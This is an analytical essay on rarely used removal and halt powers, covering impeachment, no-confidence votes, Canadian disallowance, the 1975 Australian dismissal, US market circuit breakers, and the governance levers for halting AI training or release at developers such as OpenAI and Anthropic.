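# Removal and halt powers over AI developers and systems: how rarely used powers can be kept working

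## What removal and halt powers are, and why rare use is a problem

A removal power is the authority to end a person's tenure in office early. Legislatures hold such powers over presidents and ministers, and company boards hold them over chief executives. A halt power is an authority or a mechanism that stops an activity, such as trading stocks, training an artificial intelligence (AI) model or offering that model to users. Both exist for unusual situations, so years can pass between uses, and in the meantime nobody can be sure that the power still works.

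In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic drove down share prices, US stock trading stopped four times under a rule that the exchanges had adopted years earlier. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared with advisers from trading firms. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

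Removals and halts differ from the everyday tools of control. Auditors read accounts, regulators collect reports and directors question managers all the time. This routine supervision may supply the reasons for a removal or a halt, but it ends nothing by itself. A veto blocks a proposal and leaves everything else running. A penalty responds to past conduct and can leave the offender in place, as when a company pays its fine and carries on. Removal can also happen without punishment. In 2016 Brazil's Senate removed President Dilma Rousseff by the required two thirds, but a second vote to strip her of political rights for eight years fell short of two thirds, and she ran for a Senate seat in 2018.

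Halts are harder to distinguish from vetoes. A safety committee that forbids the launch of a finished AI model vetoes a product and also interrupts a programme of work. The order is better classed as a halt, because it stops work already under way and the committee can lift it later.

### Four established forms

Impeachment is a legislature's formal accusation of an official, followed by a trial. In the United States, a simple majority of the House of Representatives brings the charges, and two thirds of the senators present must vote to convict to remove the official. In some countries, judges make the final decision. South Korea's Constitutional Court, for example, decides whether to remove an impeached president.

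A vote of no confidence requires no accusation of wrongdoing. A British government needs the support of the House of Commons to stay in office, and a majority there can withdraw that support. The government then resigns or seeks an election. Of the last four governments to lose such a vote, two resigned (in 1895 and January 1924) and two sought elections (in October 1924 and 1979), according to the Institute for Government's *Confidence motions and parliament*.

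A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can vote to dismiss them. A trigger is the event, measurement or finding that sets a removal or halt in motion, and here it is usually the directors' own loss of confidence. The change can take effect at once. For example, OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's departure and named Mira Murati as interim successor in the same statement.

A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that stops all stock trading when an index falls by a set percentage in a day, without any official having to decide. The US rule uses the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

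### Atrophy, politicization and illegitimacy

Atrophy is the loss of ability to use a power through disuse. Equipment, skills and channels of information can decay, and so can politicians' readiness to treat the power as real. British impeachment is a clear example. The Commons first used it in 1376, and the last trial ended in 1806, when the House of Lords acquitted Viscount Melville of misusing public funds. In 1999 a parliamentary committee wrote that the procedure "may be considered obsolete", according to a University of Warwick history of impeachment. Five years later, experienced members of Parliament drafted a motion to impeach the prime minister, Tony Blair, over the invasion of Iraq, but it made no progress despite a formal legal opinion supporting it. Lawyers call this desuetude. Richard Albert, in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, applies the word to written constitutional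 rules that stop binding politicians, and lists conscious, sustained disuse among the causes.

Rare use alone does not make a power stop working, though. No-confidence votes have brought down only one British government since October 1924, yet when the opposition brought such a motion in January 2019, the Commons voted on it the next day. According to the legal scholar Chris Monaghan in *What ever happened to impeachment in the United Kingdom?* (PSA Parliaments, 2022), impeachment faded because the Commons had other ways of holding ministers to account from the 1740s, and these gradually replaced it.

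Politicization is using a power, or refusing to use it, for factional advantage instead of its intended purpose. Brazil's Congress removed Rousseff over an accounting manoeuvre that earlier governments had also used, as her support was collapsing, and her allies called the removal a coup. Whether it was an abuse depends on what impeachment is for. If impeachment is partly a way to end political paralysis, Congress can fairly remove a president who can no longer govern. Politicized refusal is harder to spot. In South Africa, the governing African National Congress at first resisted attempts to hold its own president, Jacob Zuma, to account for public money spent on his private home.

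The use of a power is legitimate when those affected accept that the holder had the right to use it and used it properly. A removal can be lawful but not legitimate. In June 2012, Paraguay's lower house impeached President Fernando Lugo. The next day, the Senate gave him two hours to present a defence and removed him by 39 votes to 4. The country's Supreme Court let the result stand, but governments across the region condemned it, and the trade bloc Mercosur suspended Paraguay until it had held new elections.

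A remedy for one of these failures often makes another worse. If removal requires a supermajority, a share of votes larger than one half, a faction must win over some of its opponents before it can remove anyone. But this requirement can also prevent removal altogether. No US president has ever lost office through a Senate conviction. The threshold doesn't keep partisanship out entirely, either. Members of the House can propose impeachments knowing that the Senate will not convict, so they risk little by doing so. And where a leader's support has collapsed, as in Brazil, hostile factions can reach two thirds together.

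Regular practice would guard against a power weakening through disuse. Exchanges can rehearse a trading halt with simulated messages, but a legislature cannot rehearse removing a president, and frequent real removals would soon look like harassment. A fast, confidential decision leaves the target no time to obstruct it, but also keeps everyone else from hearing the reasons first.

Independence also has a drawback. OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 held no shares in the company, which kept their own financial interests out of their decisions. But investors and many employees did have money at stake, and not sharing that stake may have made it harder for the directors to win acceptance for their judgement.

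### The chain from information to acceptance

For a removal or halt to succeed, someone must first have information about the danger or misconduct, and a trigger must turn that information into a demand for action. People then decide whether to act, or a rule set in advance determines it. The decision must then be carried out, for example by announcing it, locking an account or stopping a machine. A removal also requires a successor who can start immediately, and a halt requires either a restart or a settled reason to stay stopped. Finally, those affected must accept the result.

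A stock market circuit breaker goes through all of this in about a quarter of an hour. Share prices feed into an index, and a 7% fall in the index triggers a halt under a rule set in advance, so nobody has to decide at the time. Exchanges and trading firms receive halt messages. Trading then reopens with auctions, which match waiting buyers and sellers of each share at a single price. Traders knew the terms before the day began, which makes them more likely to accept the halt.

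Removals depend on things that are much harder to secure, such as accurate information, because the person whose job is at risk often controls what the overseers know. When OpenAI's board removed Altman, it said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities.

Succession matters because legislators who vote to remove a president are also choosing what comes next. South Korea's constitution requires a new presidential election within 60 days of a removal. In Brazil, Vice President Michel Temer served the rest of Rousseff's term, which was more than two years. An opposition party that expects an election and a vice president who expects to become president have different motives for supporting removal.

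A chain like this can fail often even when each link is fairly reliable. Suppose that each of the six links (information, trigger, decision, execution, succession or restart, acceptance) holds nine times in ten, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. Real links are not independent, because poor information also makes a decision harder to accept, and nobody has measured the true rates. This lack of measurement is the central problem with rare use. People who use a mechanism every week find its weak link early, usually with little harm, and repair it. But they may not discover the weak link in a power used once a decade until the day they need it.

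They will also have few precedents to guide them. Altman thanked OpenAI's staff for their work in "an unclear and unprecedented situation" in a message the company published in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

### Where work on AI can stop, and who can stop it

An AI developer's work can stop at three points. The first is training, in which computers adjust a model's weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well on a large set of examples. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips and can last months. Halting training keeps a more capable model from being built, and the developer can save the unfinished weights and resume later.

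Next, employees use the new model internally before the public sees it, to test it, write software or help with further research. Outsiders see little of this stage, so a halt depends heavily on what insiders report.

The third point is release. A developer can let customers use the model over the internet while keeping the weights on computers it controls, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. It can quickly switch off access over the internet.

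Authority over one of these points does not automatically extend to the others. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured a commitment about the company's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", as quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Halting a model's release would not necessarily stop the company from using it internally.

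Company structure determines who can give such orders. In an ordinary company, each share carries a vote, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Whoever can replace the directors therefore also has indirect power over the chief executive. Some leading AI developers are instead public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Some have also given the power to choose directors to a body that exists to protect that purpose.

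At OpenAI that body is a nonprofit parent, which has a mission and no owners. The OpenAI Foundation held only 26% of the shares when the new structure took effect, against roughly 27% for Microsoft, but it appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI confirmed to California's attorney general that the Foundation has this power for as long as it holds a special class of stock. Under the restructuring plan, all but one of the Foundation's directors also took seats on the company's board, so most of the people who could remove the company's directors were those directors themselves.

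Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides control differently. It raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), but those shares carry little power over the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they own, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. An outside investor who wanted a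 new chief executive would have to persuade the directors, the trustees or the founders, because votes bought on the stock market could not force the change.

### Where the comparison is weak

The clearest evidence about halts comes from stock exchanges, but it applies only partly to AI. A market halt lasts minutes, and the same people own the same shares when it ends. A removal lasts longer and can't be fully reversed. OpenAI, for example, had a different board after Altman returned. Evidence from politics is also imperfect, because an elected president can appeal to a mandate from voters, which no chief executive has, and a company's employees can threaten to leave for a competitor, while civil servants have no comparable option.

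A stock market circuit breaker trips when an index that everyone in the market can see falls far enough. AI developers have tried to create a similar trigger with capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. But deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes tests and judgement, and the people who judge often work for the developer. A circuit breaker also stops every US stock exchange at once, whereas a developer that pauses its own training does not slow its rivals.

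Timing also matters more for AI. A trading halt that comes late still stops later trades. A developer can likewise pause training and resume it, or withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. But once outsiders have downloaded or stolen the weights, they can run the model on their own machines, and ordering the developer to stop has no effect on those copies.

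## How an unused power deters, and how it lapses

Suppose a board has had the power to dismiss its chief executive for thirty years and has never used it. Each chief executive may have behaved well for fear of dismissal, or each may have known that the directors would never dare. An outsider cannot tell which from the lack of dismissals alone.

British politicians argued over the same ambiguity shortly before the First World War, when some wondered whether the king could still refuse to sign a bill into law. No monarch had done so for two centuries. The Conservative Arthur Balfour replied that if a power ought to be used rarely, "it cannot become obsolete merely because it is rarely used". Evans (2020) quotes and rejects this remark in *Braking the law*. Balfour's logic is sound, but it could also be used to defend a power that has already lapsed.

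### When the threat is enough

A leader who weighs the consequences will refrain from misconduct when p × L > G, where p is the leader's perceived chance that the misconduct will lead to removal, L is what the leader would lose if removed, and G is what the leader would gain from the misconduct.

Suppose a chief executive could gain $4 million by hiding a product defect, but would lose $20 million in pay and future earnings if dismissed. The threat of dismissal works only if p, the chance of being dismissed for hiding the defect, is above 20%. There is an even chance that the directors find out. The chief executive thinks there is a 60% chance that the board is firm and dismisses nine in ten of the offenders it catches, and a 40% chance that it is timid and dismisses one in ten. The chance of dismissal after discovery is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. Since the chance of discovery is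 one half, p is 29%. The expected loss is $5.8 million, which is more than the gain, so the chief executive reports the defect.

Now suppose the directors catch a different breach and threaten dismissal unless it stops. The breach continues, and they do nothing. A firm board would back down like this one time in ten, and a timid board nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the board is firm falls from 60% to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%. That lowers p to 11% and the expected loss to $2.1 million, so after one empty threat, hiding the next defect pays. If the directors had carried out the threat, a successor who updated in the same way would have put p at 42%.

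The numbers are invented, but in general a threat loses its force when someone defies it and gets away with it, not just because nobody tests it. Years without misbehavior leave p unchanged, because firm and timid boards both do nothing in those years.

Real leaders rarely make this calculation, and those convinced they are right may not see their conduct as misconduct. L also varies, since a chief executive who has generous severance or is about to retire has less to lose. The larger complication is that p is the leader's belief, so a power that no longer works can keep deterring until someone defies it. A leader who thinks the power has lapsed will not be deterred, even if it still works.

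When a power successfully deters an action, the count of its uses may not show it. In 1980 the British government prepared to advise the Queen to refuse her assent to a bill from the Australian state of New South Wales. The state government let the bill lapse to avoid a formal refusal, according to *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent* (Craig, 2019).

### Desuetude and the Canadian power of disallowance

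Dalwood (2024) explains in *Original Powers* that a rule falls into desuetude, in Albert's constitutional sense, only if politicians have consciously left it unused for a long time and have publicly repudiated it. The words stay in the constitution, but politicians come to expect that nobody will act on them, and this expectation becomes a convention that makes acting on them too damaging.

Albert applies this to the Canadian government's power to disallow, or annul, provincial laws. This is a veto rather than a removal or halt power, but it shows how a written power can fade. Under the Constitution Act of 1867, each province sends its new laws to the governor general, who can annul any of them within a year on the federal cabinet's decision. Albert counts 65 disallowances from 1867 to 1896, 31 from 1896 to 1920, and 16 from 1920 to 1943. Dalwood wrote in 2024 that there had been none since.

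The decline was less smooth than those totals suggest. By early 1937 no federal government had disallowed a provincial law since 1924, and the justice minister, Ernest Lapointe, told Parliament that the power had gone unused for many years. Forsey wrote soon afterwards, in *Disallowance of Provincial Acts, Reservation of Provincial Bills, and Refusal of Assent*, that the power was "widely assumed" to be "fast becoming obsolete". But in August 1937 the same government used it against Alberta, where the radical Social Credit party had won office in 1935. The Supreme Court held in 1938 that the power still existed and that cabinet could use it without restriction, provided it followed the procedure. The last law disallowed, in 1943, was an Alberta statute that banned the sale of land to "enemy aliens" or Hutterites, a Christian communal farming sect, according to the Centre for Constitutional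 Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019).

No Canadian federal government has seriously considered disallowing a provincial law since the Second World War (Centre for Constitutional Studies, *Can the Federal Government Disallow Quebec's Anti-Religious Symbols Act*, 2019). Albert argues that the power fell out of use because another tool replaced it, as happened with impeachment in Britain. A federal government that objects to a provincial law can now ask the courts to strike it down.

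Dalwood argues that the power of disallowance has not lapsed, because nobody ever properly repudiated it. Ottawa offered to give it up in a 1971 constitutional package, which Quebec rejected. Ten years later the provinces insisted on the notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature override certain constitutional rights, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau withdrew the offer. Dalwood reads this as a deliberate decision to keep disallowance as a check on the clause. The courts cannot replace that check when a province uses the clause to shut them out, as Saskatchewan did in 2023 for a law on the names and pronouns of transgender pupils.

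Dalwood has the better legal argument, but Albert's view is still the safer forecast. A minister who disallowed a law tomorrow could cite the 1938 ruling, but the province could answer that no voter under eighty had ever lived through a disallowance. Because the power lacks acceptance, provincial governments have little reason to put p much above zero.

But forecasts of this kind are sometimes wrong. Lapointe's assessment was proved wrong after five months. Albert's chapter *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause* appeared in October 2018, and Saskatchewan invoked the clause five years later.

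### The royal veto

A bill passed by the British Parliament becomes law when the monarch assents. Queen Anne was the last to refuse, on 11 March 1708, when she blocked a bill to set up a militia in Scotland. A French-backed invasion fleet was on its way there, and her ministers feared the militia would side with it, according to MDWiki's *Scottish Militia Bill*. George V came close to refusing assent to Irish home rule in 1914.

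In 2019, the Commons twice passed Brexit legislation that the government opposed, which again raised the question of whether ministers could advise the Queen to refuse royal assent. Craig argued that she should probably follow such advice from a government that still held the confidence of the Commons. A group of lawyers replied in a letter to The Times, reproduced in Public Law for Everyone's *Royal Assent* (2019), that giving such advice would be unconstitutional because it would let ministers override Parliament. The government did not advise refusal, and both bills became law.

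For Evans that settled the matter. He adds that the procedure for signifying assent has no step at which anyone could refuse it. UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* still describes the monarch as having the right to refuse. The right may exist on paper, but ministers had two clear occasions to use it in one year and did not. Yet the same Queen's refusal had been a credible prospect for New South Wales in 1980, so whether a power is still usable can depend on whom it would be used against.

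### The Australian dismissal of 1975

Australia's governor-general represents the monarch and almost always acts on the prime minister's advice. Before 1975, no governor-general had dismissed a prime minister. According to the Parliament of Australia, the Senate had also never refused supply (the money Parliament votes for the ordinary running of government), and observers considered its restraint a settled convention.

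Both powers were used within a month. Two state premiers had broken with custom by filling vacant Labor seats in the Senate with non-Labor members, which gave Malcolm Fraser's opposition Coalition enough votes to block the budget. Rodan (2025), in *1975*, treats the two broken conventions as the conditions that made the dismissal possible. On 16 October the Senate deferred the budget bills. Gough Whitlam, the Labor prime minister, had a majority in the House of Representatives and refused to call the election that Fraser wanted, and each man waited for the other to give way.

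The governor-general, Sir John Kerr, asked the chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, for advice, and Barwick told him in writing on 10 November that he had the authority to act. At 1 p.m. the next day, Whitlam arrived to propose an election for half the Senate. Kerr handed him a letter of dismissal under section 64 of the constitution, which covers the appointment of ministers. Kerr (1975) published his reasons in *Statement by the Governor-General*. He argued that the Senate could lawfully refuse supply, that a prime minister who cannot obtain it must resign or call an election, and that the governor-general has a duty to dismiss a prime minister who refuses to do either. The constitution has its own procedure for deadlocks between the houses, but Kerr thought it too slow.

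Fraser took office as caretaker prime minister on condition that he secure supply, start no new policies and call an election. The Senate passed the budget that afternoon. The House then defeated Fraser by 64 votes to 55, according to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Act Three*, and voted no confidence in him. Kerr dissolved both houses anyway. The Coalition won a very large majority at the election on 13 December.

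The National Archives of Australia quotes Whitlam's view that governments "are made and unmade in the House of Representatives". Some constitutional experts doubt that section 64 allows the dismissal of a government with a majority there. Pearls and Irritations' *The Second Dismissal* is most critical of Kerr's refusal that afternoon to receive the Speaker with the House's vote. The Liberal politician Julian Leeser defends Kerr in *50th Anniversary of the Dismissal*, arguing that a prime minister needs supply from Parliament as a whole as well as the confidence of the House.

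The election result is weaker evidence of legitimacy than it looks, because voters were not asked whether Kerr had been entitled to force an election. The Coalition also already had a long lead in the polls when the crisis began, according to the British diplomat Morrice James in *Despatch James to Callaghan*. Still, officials obeyed the new prime minister and Labor fought the election, so Kerr had the minimal acceptance that a removal needs to take effect.

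Kerr was also lucky. If Labor's senators had known of the dismissal, they could have delayed the budget, and Fraser would have failed to get it passed, which was the one thing he was appointed to do. They didn't know because Whitlam went home for lunch without telling them. One young Senate officer had bet a colleague that Kerr would never take such a risk. The constitutional scholar Anne Twomey writes in *Parliament, the Executive and ViceRegal Reserve Powers* that Kerr could easily have ended up out of office, with Whitlam reinstated. She thinks it most likely that neither man had fully thought through the parliamentary side.

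The power worked, but it had not deterred Whitlam. According to Twomey, he never seriously considered that he might be dismissed, despite weeks of public speculation. His p was close to zero, and no value of L could make up for that. Kerr might have raised p with a plain warning, but a prime minister who is warned can ask the monarch to replace the governor-general first. In Tuvalu in 2013, the prime minister advised the Queen to dismiss the governor-general, who promptly dismissed the prime minister. Twomey concludes that the governor-general always wins such a race, because a dismissal takes effect at once while the palace delays acting on the prime minister's advice. If she is right, a governor-general can safely warn a prime minister before dismissing him. Tuvalu's parliament then met and endorsed the dismissal by voting no confidence in the dismissed government, an endorsement Kerr never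 had.

### Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment

The US Constitution has contained a power of this kind since 1967, for a president who cannot do the job and cannot or will not admit it. Under section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet send Congress a written declaration that the president is unable to do the job, and the vice president takes over the president's powers immediately. If the president objects, the vice president and cabinet have four days to send a second declaration, and Congress then has 21 days to decide. The president gets the powers back unless two thirds of both houses back the vice president. Impeachment has a lower bar, since it requires two thirds only in the Senate. Section 4 suspends the president's powers without ending the term.

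No vice president and cabinet have ever invoked Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. Deterrence can hardly be the reason, since fear of losing power does not prevent a stroke. Officials have let at least one occasion pass. In March 1981, while surgeons operated on Ronald Reagan after he was shot, aides had letters invoking it ready, but the cabinet never signed them. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, the House of Representatives urged Vice President Mike Pence to use the section against Donald Trump. Pence declined because he considered it a remedy for incapacity, a view about the power's purpose that falls well short of repudiation in Albert's sense.

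Section 3, under which a president hands over power voluntarily, has been used more often. George W. Bush and Joe Biden both used it for a few hours during medical procedures. Those transfers showed that a vice president can take over smoothly when everyone agrees, but not what would happen in a dispute where two people both claim to be in charge.

### Whether small, frequent uses would help

Holders could keep a power from lapsing by using it often in minor cases, but they might then come to use it too readily. Westminster offers some evidence of this. Only a minister can propose new public spending there, so a backbencher's bill that costs money cannot advance unless a minister moves a resolution to fund it. Ministers used to do so as a courtesy once the Commons had approved a bill in principle, but recent governments have increasingly declined, as Evans shows. The veto still works fully,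 but ministers use it to stop bills they could not defeat in a vote. They blocked one bill that the Commons had backed by 229 votes to 44 and another that it had backed by 283 to none.

In the deterrence condition, frequent use raises p but can lower L. Suppose dismissals in the earlier example became so routine that p rose to 60% but losing the job cost only $5 million. The expected loss would be $3 million, and hiding the defect would be profitable again.

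Holders who fear that casual use will weaken a power may let it lapse. Albert, in *The Reincarnation of the Notwithstanding Clause*, describes the clause as stuck "between illegitimacy and desuetude". New Zealand partly addressed this problem in 1995, when it replaced its own spending rule with a veto that the government must formally justify each time. This makes casual use more awkward without preventing use.

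### Telling deterrence from decay

A record of the times when the holders had grounds to act, and what happened next, is more informative than a count of how often they used the power. If leaders repeatedly do what the power exists to prevent and nothing follows, the power is probably decaying.

A resignation under threat of removal is almost as good evidence that a removal power works as an actual removal. Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974 when conviction in the Senate looked certain, so impeachment had force then, whether or not it still does. But leaders resign for many reasons, so a resignation is good evidence only if the threat was specific and the resignation came soon after it.

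A warning can also change conduct, though it is sometimes hard to tell how much of the change it caused. The effect is clear in the New South Wales case, because the state wanted its bill and dropped it after learning that it would be refused. It is less clear in a Queensland case from 1987. The premier, Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen, had lost his party's support, and the governor warned him that if he resigned hoping to be reappointed, he might not be. He was out of office within weeks, but his party would have forced him out anyway, so the warning was only part of the cause.

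Successful trials show that procedures and equipment still work. Reserve powers, which a monarch's representative can use without ministers' advice, get no such regular check, although lawyers like to compare them to a fire extinguisher, which is inspected every year.

Where a trial is impossible, an outsider can still ask the holders of a power who would act, by what document, who would receive it and who would take over that afternoon. Kerr could have answered most of these questions in November 1975, but nobody at Westminster could say at what point in the procedure a royal refusal would come. Twomey recommends working through such questions in advance, which she calls war-gaming. In one of her examples, a government with a tiny majority loses a confidence vote only because some of its members have gone home early. She concludes that the governor-general should give it a reasonable time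 to win a fresh vote before doing anything else. Some Australian states already allow eight days by law.

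## Testing a halt that almost never happens: stock-market circuit breakers

On several Saturdays a year, while the market is closed, US stock exchanges send the messages that would halt all trading and then the messages that would restart it.

The market-wide circuit breaker had its first serious use in March 2020, when it halted trading four times. Exchanges had introduced it in 1988, and it had stopped trading on only one day before 2020, 27 October 1997. The version in force in 2020 dated from 2012 and had never tripped. March 2020 therefore shows how well a mechanism works when people have tested it often but rarely needed it.

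### From a falling index to a reopening auction

According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, the system that combines prices from all the exchanges calculates, at 7:00 a.m. and again at 8:00 a.m., the S&P 500 values that would be 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous close. The exchanges have revised these percentages several times after crashes. From 9:30 a.m., when regular trading opens, the system receives a new value of the index every second.

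When the index falls 7%, the system broadcasts a breach message. Each exchange then sends a separate halt message for every security listed on it, so one reading of the index triggers more than 9,000 halts. Fifteen minutes later, the listing exchanges send resume messages and hold their reopening auctions. Other exchanges that trade the same stock wait until its listing exchange has reopened it.

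A fall of 13% triggers the same sequence. Each of these two levels can stop trading only once a day, so if the market recovers and then drops back through 7%, trading continues. After a fall of 20%, the exchange holds no reopening auction that day.

The circuit breakers depend on one index. Its publisher, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates it separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London and compares the results. But in 2021 nobody outside the company calculated it independently, which the Working Group called a single point of failure. The company said it intended to have a separate organisation do so.

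### The four halts of March 2020

The falls in this table are measured from the previous day's close, and the times are New York times.

| Date | Trading stopped | Reopening auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
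| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the stocks in the index had held their opening auctions. Even so, the basic mechanism worked all four times. Trading stopped promptly in all 9,000-plus stocks and funds, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. All other securities had reopened within 30 minutes, according to the *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US exchanges.

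The problems were in the markets linked to stocks. Options, which are contracts to buy or sell a stock at a set price, must stop trading when stocks do. The options exchanges halted about 900,000 options series, but some reacted slowly to the halt messages, and the exchanges later had to cancel about 5,000 trades. About 4,800 of those were on exchanges run by Nasdaq, which then changed its systems to remove the delay.

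Futures on the stock indexes trade mainly at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff listened to a conference call run by the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and stopped trading by hand when they heard that the index had fallen 7%. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during these delays. CME let those trades stand, so whether a late trade counted depended on the market. None of the Working Group's recommendations would have replaced the conference call.

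The people involved also had plenty of warning. Futures had fallen to their overnight limit before each of the three morning halts, and on 18 March the index slid for about two hours before it was down 7%. NYSE had opened the call before every halt. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, by contrast, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. March 2020 provides good evidence about the automatic part of the system, but little about how the manual part would cope with a crash as sudden as the one in 2010.

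### Whether the halts calmed the market

The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It found that second-to-second movements in quoted prices were unusually large on the four days, but soon after the reopening auctions they settled to about the level of other days in that turbulent spring.

The exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and they wanted to keep it unchanged. The SEC also had some stake in the rule, having approved it, but was more sceptical about the same evidence. It agreed that the halts had stopped and restarted trading as designed and had apparently done no harm. But it called the evidence on whether they reduced volatility inconclusive. Prices usually move most just after the market opens and then settle, so they might have settled without a halt. Three of the halts also came so early that there was almost no earlier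 trading to compare with. The halt on 18 March did allow a comparison, and volatility in some securities seems to have risen after it.

The SEC is right about this. To measure the effect, researchers would need similar crashes in which trading continued, but the rule always stops trading after a 7% fall. Tests can't provide this evidence because they show only whether the halt works, not whether stopping trading helps.

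### What the tests cover

The operators of the price feeds run four tests a year. OPRA (2025), which distributes US options prices, scheduled the 2026 tests for 11 April, 25 July, 12 September and 5 December. Before 2020 each exchange had to join at least two tests a year, but taking part was optional for most trading firms. In 2018 NYSE made one test a year compulsory for certain important members, and the Working Group recommended that the other exchanges do the same. Each firm would also have to attest that it could receive the halt and resume messages, or had tried to, and that it could send orders afterwards. Annual participation was still compulsory for certain members in 2026, according to NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026).

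Preparing for a test led to one of the most useful discoveries. Until 2019 the exchanges had never jointly tested what would happen on the morning after a 20% fall had closed the market. While preparing the first such test, they found that they planned to reopen in different ways and that one of the price feeds would have rejected the listing exchanges' official closing prices on the day of the closure.

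Engineers call a defect like this a dormant fault because it stays hidden in an idle mechanism until someone tests or needs the mechanism. A proof test is a scheduled trial meant to find such faults. Here the exchanges found the faults just by having to write down what each exchange would do.

The exchanges agreed to use their normal opening procedures, but did not change their rules until March 2020 or test the new arrangement together until that September. If the 12.2% fall on 16 March had reached 20%, they would have reopened the next day under arrangements they were revising that month and had not yet tested. After the successful test, they decided they did not need to repeat it in 2021. Another test of the full-day closure was scheduled for September 2026.

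### Why the regulator asked for more

NYSE applied in July 2021 to make the 2012 rule permanent. The SEC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2021) raised two problems. The proposal required certain member firms, but not NYSE itself, to take part in tests. It also did not provide for ongoing assessment of whether the design, including the trigger levels and the hours when they apply, would still suit the market as trading changed.

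Testing whether messages arrive on time cannot show whether the halt rule itself is out of date. In the 1990s, for example, triggers were set in index points, and rising share prices made them much too easy to reach.

The SEC approved NYSE's amended proposal in March 2022. NYSE must now join every industry-wide test. Firms must report any message they could not process, and NYSE must keep the records. After any halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis of how the mechanism performed. They must also review the rule whenever the market falls by more than 5% or an exchange changes how it reopens after a halt. If they recommend a change to the rule, they must send the SEC a report.

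The 5% rule is a sensible way to learn about a mechanism that seldom operates. Falls of 5% are more common than falls of 7%, so the exchanges can study near misses instead of waiting years for the next halt. Outside scrutiny is otherwise scarce. The SEC asked for public comment on the proposal and received none.

### How often to test

Reliability engineers have a formula for how the time between tests affects an idle device. Suppose that dormant faults arise at a constant rate of λ per year and that a proof test every T years finds and repairs all of them. The chance that the device has broken by t years after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). An emergency could come at any time before the next test, so the useful figure is the average of this chance over the whole interval, known as the average probability of failure on demand:

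average probability of failure = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

When λT is small, this is approximately λT/2, because the chance of a fault rises almost linearly from zero to λT over the interval and the emergency comes, on average, halfway through it.

If λ = 0.2, or one fault every five years on average, a device tested quarterly fails in about 2.5% of emergencies. With yearly tests it fails in about 9%, and with tests every five years, in about 37%. The approximation is close for yearly tests, at 10%, but much too high for five-year gaps, at 50%. These figures are averages, and the risk is highest just before a test. A device untested for eight years has about an 80% chance of being broken.

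The formula optimistically assumes a constant fault rate, perfect tests and full repair. Faults tend to follow changes such as new software or new staff, so a test soon after a change is more useful than one at a random date.

Tests that miss even a small share of faults can leave a halt much less reliable. Suppose that quarterly tests detect 90% of the faults in the example, and the other 10% stay hidden until a complete overhaul every ten years. The detectable faults cause failure in about 2.2% of emergencies. The hidden faults arise at a rate of only 0.02 a year, but because they accumulate for ten years, they cause failure in about 9%. The total failure rate is about 11%, more than four times the rate with perfect tests. Running the same test more often would barely help, so testing something new would be better, as the exchanges did in 2019.

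In January 2023, an automatic check at NYSE found a fault, but staff did not fix it. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), staff had switched on the exchange's backup trading system one evening for maintenance. When they finished, they sent the shutdown command to the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. An automatic check of the backup system then failed. Staff assumed the unfinished maintenance was the only reason and marked the failure as resolved.

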